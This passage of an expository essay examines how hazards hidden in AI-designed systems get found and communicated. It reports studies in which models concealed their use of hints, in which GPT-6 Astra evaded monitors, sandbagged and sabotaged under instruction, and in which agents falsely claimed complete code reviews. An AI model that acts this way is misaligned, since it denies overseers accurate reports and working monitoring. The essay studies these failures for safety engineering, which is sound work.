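Researchers can test for this by planting a hint that changes a model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which older models disclosed that they had used a hint in well under 20% of cases. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models followed a source document. GPT-4o mostly departed from it without mentioning this in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet mostly argued that the source was misinformation, so a reader could see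 that it had decided against the document.

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's chain of thought than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is "less likely to include incriminating information in its CoT". When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

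OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of steganography. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors rely on the chain of thought, a less revealing one could also reduce the number of flags.

Davies and Bearman, who reviewed the published disclosures, write that Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's reasoning remains readable. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will copy Astra's architecture and extend it until people can't read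 a model's reasoning at all.

Much of a design record would still be useful even if the reasons it gives weren't the real ones. An engineer can check that 12 litres at 2 litres a second takes 6 seconds, no matter how the agent arrived at 8. The "faked" rational process that Parnas and Clements recommended would produce this kind of record.

The real reason for a design choice matters when it would reveal a hazard. For example, the agent that keeps the time of the last pump start in ordinary memory, where a power cut will erase it, could record that this memory is fast and meets the requirement, when it actually chose the simplest option that passed the test. No calculation in the record is wrong, so checking the record would not expose the problem. Searching the chain of thought might, but if Astra's tendency to leave out incriminating information extends to ordinary design work, that search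 would be less useful.

An agent's actions are easier to establish than its reasons. A reviewer can use the log of its commands to discover that it never ran a test it claims to have passed, but not to learn why it made a choice.

### When somebody asks for a record

Agents may have documented so little in 2025 simply because nobody required it. The large difference between Claude Code and Devin gives this some support, since it suggests that tools and instructions matter. Do and colleagues also reduced agents' unrequested changes by a third to a half with guidelines and better tools. A project could easily refuse any code change that comes without a documentation change, and drift as De Michele and Tantithamthavorn measure it would immediately fall to zero. But an agent could satisfy such a rule with one line in a changelog, just as it can pass a test without meeting the requirement it was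 written to check.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. All the files would have fitted into each model's working memory at once. The researchers then checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen one line that appeared nowhere else.

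Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews. This is what they reported about those incomplete reviews, for four of the models and for all 12 together:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
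| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Overall, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. If the agents had been searching a design for hazards, readers who believed the false claims would have thought that no undiscovered hazards remained in files the agents had never opened.

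This is strong evidence that asking for an honest account is not enough. But the evidence comes from reports on a review, and an agent may be more accurate about code it has just written.

Agents' admissions seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. With only 21 cases, the true error rate for admissions could be as high as about 13%. But if the pattern holds, an engineer can mostly believe an agent that reports a weakness, and should spend her time checking the safeguards it says are finished.

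A machine can do some of that checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra picks out the claims in a report and compares each one with the log. They told Astra which types of false claim to look for, based on the false claims that agents had admitted. The detector scored 93.1% on 419 reports, measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. Astra scored about 13 points lower when they only asked it whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Automatic checks could therefore catch many false claims before a person relies on them, at least in sessions like these.

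None of these experiments required a full design record like the pump's and compared it with the finished system. This kind of detector also checks only the claims an agent makes, so it would miss any hazard the record leaves out.

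## Whether a machine can list every latent path in a design

When a design record leaves out a hazard, somebody has to find it by searching the design itself. Engineers have done this by hand for decades, but the work is so slow that they usually search only the most dangerous parts of a system. A machine that searched the whole system would raise f, the share of hazards that somebody finds or records. It could search human designs as well as AI designs, so f would rise for both.

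### Tracing the paths in a circuit

On 21 November 1960, NASA tried to launch an uncrewed Mercury capsule on a Redstone rocket. The engine shut down almost at once, and the rocket settled back onto the pad after rising about ten centimetres. Two cables in its tail had pulled out in the wrong order because the control cable was too long for this rocket. The grounding cable came out about three hundredths of a second before the control cable. In that interval, current returned through the relay meant to cut the engine at the end of powered flight. The relay worked as built, but nobody had known that current could take this path.

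Boeing developed sneak circuit analysis for NASA in the late 1960s to find such paths before a launch. Marshall Space Flight Center's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electromechanical Systems* (1995) sets out the method:

1. Collect the diagrams and wire lists for the system as built.
2. Redraw the circuit as "network trees", which show every route from power to ground.
3. Match each part of a tree to one of five patterns. The simplest is a single line from power to ground. The most troublesome is the H, in which a crossbar joins two such lines.
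4. Ask the questions on the clue list for that pattern. The list for the H has more than 60.
5. Check each suspected sneak circuit against the latest drawings and equipment, then report it with a recommended correction.

Almost half of critical sneak circuits come from the H pattern. In an invented example, a pump panel has a start switch that feeds the pump's relay and a test button that feeds a warning lamp so that operators can check the bulb. Each circuit has its own 24-volt supply. An engineer wants the lamp to light whenever the pump runs, so she adds a wire between the relay's feed and the lamp's feed, forming the crossbar of an H.

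| Start switch | Test button | Lamp | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Released | Off | Off |
| Closed | Released | On | Runs |
| Open | Pressed | On | Runs |
| Closed | Pressed | On | Runs |

The third row is the sneak circuit. Current from the test button flows backwards along the new wire into the relay, so anyone who tests the bulb also starts the pump. A tester would miss this by closing the start switch, which runs the pump and lights the lamp as the engineer intended, or by pressing the button and watching only the lamp. An analyst who asks whether current can flow backwards along the crossbar finds the problem immediately, and a diode, which lets current pass only one way, fixes it.

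ECSS explains that an ordinary design review is hard to reproduce because different reviewers notice different things. Clue lists make the search more systematic. But many of the clues come from experience with earlier designs, so the lists may not include a clue for a new kind of mistake.

The method takes a lot of specialised labour. Because of the cost, Marshall Space Flight Center advises engineers to use it only where the potential for a hazard is high. Analysts can't finish until the designers stop changing the drawings. ECSS noted in 1997 that computer tools could do some of the work, such as tracing paths. AI could do more of it, including reading untidy drawings and answering the clue questions. It could also repeat the analysis after every change.

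Path tracing also depends on drawings that show the paths. ECSS warns that it is unlikely to find much in a complicated system that engineers have drawn as a few "black boxes". It works best on electrical systems made of separate parts. A learned component is a black box, since an analyst can trace the wires that lead into it but not what happens inside. Tracing wires would not have explained Thompson's evolved circuit either, because some of its cells had an effect even though they had no connection to the output.

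### Why nobody can check every state

The panel has two switches and therefore four states, which fit in a small table. Each additional switch doubles the number. A panel with 40 two-position switches has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 × 10¹², and one with 60 has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a million states a second would need 13 days for the 40 switches and about 36,500 years for the 60. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time.

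Listing every state is even harder for software, where two 32-bit whole numbers have more combinations than 60 switches. The order of events can also matter, as when a pump restarts before its seal has cooled, so even a complete list of states would leave out some hazards.

Engineers call this problem state explosion. One response is to check only a sample. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, describe a tool that looks for nearly unused logic in chip designs by checking a fixed number of input combinations. Sneak circuit analysis avoids the problem by listing routes instead of states, because the panel has few routes no matter how many times an operator presses its buttons.

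### Proving a property without listing the states

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property in every state its model allows, deals with all the states together. Suppose a plant has 40 valves, and valves A and B must never be open at the same time because the chemicals behind them react. The controller moves one valve at a time. It opens A only if B is closed, and B only if A is closed. The proof has two parts:

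1. Every valve is closed at the start, so A and B are not both open.
2. If A and B are not both open before a step, they are not both open after it. A step that opens one of them requires the other to be closed, and no other step opens either.

It follows that A and B are never open together, however many steps the controller takes and whatever the other 38 valves do. In symbols, where I(s) means that the property holds in state s, and s₀ is the starting state:

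I(s₀) is true, and for every permitted step from s to s′, I(s) implies I(s′)

These few checks cover all 1.1 × 10¹² states. Real proofs are harder because the property engineers care about often doesn't carry over from one step to the next by itself, so they have to find a stronger property that does.

The proof establishes only the property that somebody stated. If the controller closes both valves while a pump is still pushing liquid towards them, a pipe may burst even though the proof is correct. The proof also applies only to the model. Suppose the model treats a valve as closed as soon as the controller sends the command, but a real valve takes two seconds to close. In the real plant, A and B can then both be partly open during that time.

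In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. The proof depended on a model that assumed the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped. But an engineer who never considered that the pipe could burst won't ask for a proof that it can't. For a learned component, even a known requirement can be impossible to state formally. For example, nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels precisely enough to prove that a car will brake for one.

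### A slot for every unsafe action

Before anyone can prove that a design avoids its hazards, someone has to list them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that Leveson developed, does this by examining each action that a controller can take. For the action "start the pump" in the solvent system, an analyst might write:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
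|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | A tank that needs solvent for cooling runs dry. |
| The controller takes it when it shouldn't | The pump starts while a technician is working on it. |
| The timing or order is wrong | The pump restarts before its seal has cooled. |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump runs dry for more than 15 seconds. |

The third row describes the hazard the programmer created by raising the flow timeout. STPA requires the analyst to consider timing for every action, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a suspicious line of code. This requirement also makes the analysis very tedious, so a language model is an obvious choice for the job.

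However, a model that writes the whole analysis freely may skip rows. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prevents this. The model first lists the controllers and their actions. Ordinary code then creates a slot for each combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill every slot with either a hazard or a reason why none applies.

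The first step is the weak point. If the model leaves out a controller there, the code creates no slots for it, and the finished table still looks complete. Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with five models on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. The tool listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The shorter lists probably omit some hazards, but the researchers had no complete list to compare them with, and the longer lists may just contain more repetition.

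In the same experiment, DeepSeek-V3's answer broke off in eight slots, and the tool recorded these slots as "not applicable". The tool logged what had happened, but an engineer who read only the table could think that the model had assessed those eight cases and ruled them out.

Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured how much models miss in the first step. They asked four models to list every sensor and actuator (a part that acts on the system, such as a motor or valve) in the descriptions of 100 patented systems. They worded the question in up to four ways and combined the answers. The models then voted on which items to keep and which were different names for the same part.

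| Method | Share of real parts found (recall) | Share of listed items that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Two queries | 87.8% | 33.1% |
| Three queries | 90.7% | 22.5% |
| Four queries | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four queries, then four rounds of checking | 81.4% | 73.8% |

The 92% is a share of components, not of hazards. About five in six items on that list were wrong or duplicates. Checking removed most of these, but also some real parts.

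Omissions from a parts list matter more when code combines the parts. Chen and Fleming's program produces a case for every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and type of unsafe action, which raised the average number of cases per patent from 4, when the models wrote freely, to 111. But if a list contains 81.4% of the sensors and 81.4% of the actuators, and the omissions are unrelated, the program can produce only about 66% of the combinations (0.814² ≈ 0.66), even if the list includes every controller. With 92.1% of each, it can produce about 85%.

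These models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and a patent describes a machine only vaguely. An AI that has just designed a system has the parts list and the code, so it should omit far fewer components. Chen and Fleming think some errors will remain as long as the analysis depends on ordinary language, because "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" may or may not refer to the same part. They suggest translating the results into mathematical form so that formal methods can check them.

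### Old flaws in well-tested code

AI has had its most striking successes in searching code. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially made available to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In the searches described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a model rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of Mythos then each examined a different file, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test for them. Another copy filtered out trivial reports.

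The oldest flaw they describe was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a computer over a network. Two mistakes combined to cause it, a missing check that made no difference in normal use and an error on a path that normal data could never reach. This is a clear case of a latent path, and reviewers had missed it since 1998. Finding it took about 1,000 runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and led to several dozen other findings.

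Mythos also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. The mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability when somebody reorganised the code in 2010. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the problem. A line can run correctly until it has to process a video with very unusual properties, so the number of times tests run a line is a poor guide to latent paths.

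Mythos doesn't list every path, however. Its copies start where flaws seem likely, and the search produces no record of which paths are safe. If a copy reports no flaws, the file may be sound, or the copy may have looked in the wrong place.

Carlini and colleagues also concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to confirm. A standard tool detects them when the program runs, so the model can reliably confirm a correct guess. A pump that restarts with a hot seal triggers no such signal, because the program is behaving exactly as written. Only someone who knows about seals can tell that anything is wrong. Searching physical systems for hazards therefore requires something like the STPA table, which defines what would count as harm.

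### How many of the findings were real

Anthropic publishes running totals for its search of open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced before anyone had assessed it. The totals for 2 November 2026, from Anthropic (2026), were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
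| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and they confirmed 94.2% of those. If Anthropic sent them the most promising ones first, a larger share of the rest will be false positives. The 5,087 reports also include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, which it says may contain false positives.

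Mythos's findings were valid more often than its severity ratings were accurate. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid, but only 62.4% as serious as Mythos had rated them.

Outside evidence is less reassuring. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. It listed 202 findings as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. At curl, a common tool for transferring data, five reported findings yielded one real vulnerability. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but he considers AI tools very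 useful for finding flaws. He objects that Anthropic's figures are inconsistent, since its dashboard at the time counted 421 patched findings and the ledger listed only 202.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier also found the data suspicious and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He and David Lie had reported in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the same blog, that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. If they are right, Anthropic's lead is smaller, but the ability to find old flaws is more widespread.

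The dispute is mostly about precision, and a withdrawn report takes up some of a maintainer's time. For hidden hazards, recall matters more. A search could produce no false alarms and still miss nine out of ten hazards, and Anthropic's totals would not show it.

### The flaw whose cause was already known

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. One or both had been present in every version for more than ten years. In some circumstances, the flaws let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in.

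Clubic's *Ces failles critiques de PHP dormaient depuis des années* (2026) reports that a PHP developer had already identified the cause of one of the flaws in 2024. If a request used up its allowed memory, PHP could stop in the middle of building a piece of data and later treat the unfinished piece as complete. No one could show that an attacker could exploit this, every proposed repair risked breaking existing software, and the discussions stalled. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) says that the maintainers were not at first concerned about the problem.

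The security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and had shown by 11 August that the flaw was dangerous, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The developers had known about the feature for two years, but not about the harm it could do. An AI search can therefore raise f without finding new features, by working out what the known ones make possible.

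Human expertise still contributed. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Ryan Austin, a researcher at Calif, as saying that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". In an interview in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said there was "a lot of noise" among AI-reported flaws. He also expects companies to use these tools on software before releasing it. That would matter more for new AI designs than finding old flaws, because companies could find the hazards before anyone depends on the system.

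### Estimating how many hazards remain

No search can count the hazards it missed, but two searches together allow an estimate. The method comes from biology, where researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. With two reviewers who search the same design separately, the formula is:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

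Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 hazards and the second finds 50, including 25 of the first reviewer's 40, or 62.5%. If the second reviewer finds the same share of all hazards, those 50 are 62.5% of the total, so the total is 80. Together the reviewers have found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65, so about 15 remain. Chance alone makes this estimate rough, with a standard 95% interval of about 2 to 27 remaining hazards.

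The formula assumes that the reviewers' successes are independent. If both overlook the same kinds of hazard, it gives a falsely reassuring answer. In this table the design really has 80 hazards in both cases, but in the second case neither reviewer is able to see 28 of them:

| | Independent reviewers | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first | 40 | 40 |
| Found by the second | 50 | 50 |
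| Found by both | 25 | 38 |
| Found by at least one | 65 | 52 |
| Estimated total | 80 | about 53 |
| Estimated to remain | 15 | fewer than 1 |
| Actually remain | 15 | 28 |

When the reviewers share blind spots, they agree more and find fewer hazards, yet the estimate suggests that they have found almost every hazard. A manager who saw only the second column of results would probably approve the design.

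The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers describe the same hazard differently. Tetteh and colleagues compared lists of hazards from different models. When they matched items by identifier, the lists disagreed completely, even where items referred to the same controller. Matching by shared words also missed many matches, and gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. If two reviewers share 25 hazards but a program recognises only 10 of them, the estimated total rises from 80 to 200.

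Another way to estimate recall is to plant known hazards in a design and see how many a search finds, as Smyth and colleagues did with defects in their review tasks. If an AI finds 60 real hazards and 16 of the 20 planted ones, its recall appears to be 80%, and the design should contain about 75 real hazards. But people can plant only hazards they have thought of, which are probably easier to find than those they haven't.

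### Whether the reviewers share blind spots

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same missile-defence program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but in 1,255 cases two or more failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

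Language models have more in common than those students. They learn from much of the same text, and companies often copy each other's methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Choosing the same wrong answer is different from overlooking the same hazard, but the result suggests that a second model would not be an independent reviewer.

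Chen and Fleming's results provide a more direct test. One query missed 34.4% of the parts on average. If four queries had been independent, together they would have missed 0.344⁴, or about 1.4%. They missed 7.9%, more than five times as many. The second query helped about as much as an independent one would have, but the third and fourth added little. Some of these misses may be disagreements about what to call a part, but repeating the question doesn't bring the number of missed parts to zero.

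The PHP flaws show how agreement between searches can wrongly suggest that little remains to be found. OpenAI's researchers independently identified the same weakness as Calif on the same day, and a separate investigation by the security firm Wiz later found serious flaws. Accounts differ on whether Wiz found the same flaws or an additional one. Two days after the repairs came out, the PHP project published an advisory about a related flaw in the repaired versions, as The Vanguard USA reports. According to Clubic, Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, although Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

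A search by an older model is also a poor guide to what a newer one will find. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the 271 may have been new, but most were probably there when the earlier model searched. Running Opus 4.6 several more times might have produced almost the same short list each time, leading to a confident estimate that few flaws remained.

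Shared blind spots are a particular problem for AI-designed systems. If the model that wrote a pump controller missed the fact that a seal needs time to cool, a second copy that searches the code for hazards will miss it too. When the same model searches a human design, its blind spots are less likely to match the designer's. AI search could therefore raise f more for human designs than for AI ones, unless a company searches with different methods from those it used to design. Nobody seems to have measured this, although it would be easy to test by having models search for hazards in their own designs and in human ones.

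Checking a design with different methods is probably more useful than checking it with more copies of the same model. Random testing and human review had both missed the FFmpeg flaw that Mythos found, and a program that traces every wire may find a path that a language model overlooks. A proof can rule out a whole class of hazards, including ones that no reviewer noticed.

Schneier and Lie argue in Schneier on Security that models perform best on software like the widely used projects in their training data. They expect Mythos to be weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and older embedded systems. If so, these searches will probably miss the largest share of latent paths in machines that can injure people directly. A company reviewing such a machine would do well to include an engineer who has worked with that kind of machine.

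## Whether recorded hazards reach the people who test and operate the system

After a search finds a hazard or an agent records it, testers and operators still have to learn about it. In the formula H = N × p × (1 − f × c), c is the share of found or recorded hazards that they hear about and understand. AI could bring f, the share of hazards that are found or recorded, close to 1 and still leave c low, because it writes much faster than people read.

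### A warning on page 9,000

Suppose an AI designs a chemical plant and leaves a perfect 10,000-page record of it. Page 9,000 has a warning that the solvent pump's seal may fail if the pump starts twice within ten minutes. No operator has read that page. One view is that the hazard is still hidden, since the operators will restart the pump just as they would if the page didn't exist.

The opposite view is that nobody has to read as far as a warning on page 9,000, because an AI can find it in seconds. If an operator asks whether she may restart the pump, the AI can give her the warning and its page number. This is a real improvement over a paper manual, which helps only readers who know roughly where to look.

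However, it works only if she asks, and people don't ask about hazards they don't suspect. Operators restart pumps all the time, so she has no more reason to ask about this restart than about any other.

Retrieval is more useful once something has visibly gone wrong. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, retells Microsoft's report on an outage that November. A fix from July contained a bug that could lock up the company's gateway servers under a certain kind of load. The bug had no effect for over three months, then cut off email for many businesses for almost 24 hours. Microsoft said that AI agents played no part. Even if someone had recorded the bug, engineers would have had no reason to look up an old fix the day before the outage. But once the servers locked up, they could have searched the records for possible causes and might have ended the outage sooner.

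An AI could also check each action at the controls against the record and give warnings without being asked. This would help operators who don't suspect a hazard, but it could easily produce too many warnings. If the record lists 5,000 hazards and each triggers a false warning once every 1,000 hours, the operator gets five false warnings an hour, or 40 in an eight-hour shift. She will probably start to dismiss warnings unread.

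### What Naur thought nobody could write down

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that even a complete record would leave out the most important part of a design, which is the programmers' understanding of the program. He called this understanding their "theory" and considered it the main product of programming. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

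According to Naur, programmers with a theory of their program know three things that go beyond its documents: what each part corresponds to in the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to change the program to meet a new demand. To make a good change, they have to notice that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could write rules for recognizing this kind of resemblance, just as nobody can for which faces look alike.

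His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A, and sent its proposed changes to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions. Later, other programmers took over without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the later additions had made it useless.

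In this case, motivated readers had the recorded information but didn't absorb it. That is a failure of c, even if f was perfect. The case shows that readers missed what somebody had written, which is a weaker claim than Naur's that nobody could have written it. Naur had only two cases, which he knew partly from what others told him, and neither was about safety.

In the same case, personal advice from group A worked because group A reviewed every proposal, so group B didn't need to know what to ask. If the AI that designed a plant remained available, a company could likewise send it each proposed change, test plan and operating procedure. Someone who wanted a faster pump restart might then hear about the seal even if they hadn't suspected a problem.

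But an AI designer's understanding of the plant may not remain available. A copy of the model that starts work five years later has the same general knowledge, but knows about this plant only what the records contain. It is in group B's position unless it can recover the theory from the log. Naur called rebuilding a theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", but he was writing about people, and an AI can read far more of a log than a person can. Researchers could test whether a copy can recover the theory by giving the same flawed proposals to the original session and to a fresh copy with the log, and counting how many flaws each one notices.

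Asking the designer also helps only if the answers are true, and AI agents often report their own work inaccurately. A layout search has no theory of the design to ask about. A review of proposals covers only what people plan, so it would not stop a night-shift operator from pressing the start button twice.

### 833 hours of reading

Instead of waiting for questions, an engineer could read everything. Suppose an AI lists 5,000 latent paths in a design and she needs ten minutes to assess each one:

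5,000 × 10 minutes = 50,000 minutes ≈ 833 hours

That is nearly 21 working weeks of 40 hours. If 1% of the paths are serious, she has to find 50 among 4,950 harmless ones. Even if she recognises 90% of the serious paths and wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless ones, her list contains 45 serious paths and about 248 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the flagged paths are serious, so someone has to go through them again.

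An AI could rank the paths so that she reads the worst ones first. In this table, the ranking is good but not perfect, and puts 45 of the 50 serious paths in the top 500:

| What the engineer reads | Hours | Serious paths she reads | Serious paths left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 833 | 50 | 0 |
| 500 at random | 83 | about 5 | about 45 |
| The top 500 in the ranking | 83 | 45 | 5 |

Ranking the paths mostly solves the engineer's lack of time, but it also lets the AI decide which 4,500 paths nobody reads, so the engineer depends on its judgement of severity. If the AI overrated severity, as Claude tends to do with the vulnerabilities it finds, the engineer would waste time on minor paths at the top of the list. Ranking a serious path too low is more dangerous, because nobody will read that path and notice the mistake.

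She could check the ranking by reading a random sample of the lower 4,500. Reading 300 would take 50 hours, and the sample would have only about a 29% chance of including any of the five serious paths. If she found none, she could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 44 serious paths remained, which is little reassurance because the whole list has 50.

A ranking of single paths can also miss combinations. The pump's longer timeout and its automatic retry look minor, and an AI that assessed them separately could rank both near the bottom. But 5,000 paths form about 12.5 million pairs, so also listing the pairs would bring back the problem the ranking was supposed to solve.

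### How much reviewers read

Software companies already face a version of this problem, because people are supposed to review code before it goes into use. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target, but only in the tenth month:

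| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Together these figures suggest that each reviewer faced roughly three and a half times as many lines.

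Reviewers didn't read three and a half times as much. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, but that is unlikely to have suddenly become twice as common. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Since the total number of pull requests also tripled, roughly nine times as many were merged without human review.

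Despite this, He and colleagues found no increase in reversals of earlier changes or in the other signs of trouble they could measure. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects and incidents. A hazard nobody has noticed would not lead to a reversal. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so results may differ at other companies.

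*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found a smaller difference. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. But human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code, including code without signs of AI. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of accepted pull requests people made with AI received no comment or review from anyone else.

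### One engineer and half a million lines

The most extreme case so far is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator, Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't a neutral source.

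At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need 39 working weeks to read the Rust version's roughly 780,000 lines once. Sumner relied on other checks. For each change, two more copies of Claude received only the new code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real errors, and he read a lot of the code himself alongside the original. He also had a test suite that didn't depend on the programming language and contained more than a million individual checks.

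The results look good so far. Bun lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and then broke), all since fixed, and says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, confirmed that Claude Code contained the new version, but noted in July that Bun had released it only on its test channel.

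One of the regressions resembles the warning on page 9,000. Bun keeps a list of filenames that grows in blocks of 2,048. Claude set the block size to 64 and accurately noted in a comment beside the number that it was a placeholder, to be replaced with the proper value in a later phase. But the placeholder remained in the code. It cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed in real projects that exceeded the limit.

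Bun is also an unusually favourable case, because Claude was translating a human design and kept its structure. Sumner says that anyone who understands the old code understands the new code. In Naur's terms, the programmers could apply their theory of the old program to the translation. If Claude had designed half a million lines from scratch, nobody would have had a theory of the program, and there would have been no existing test suite.

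### What people understand after AI has helped them

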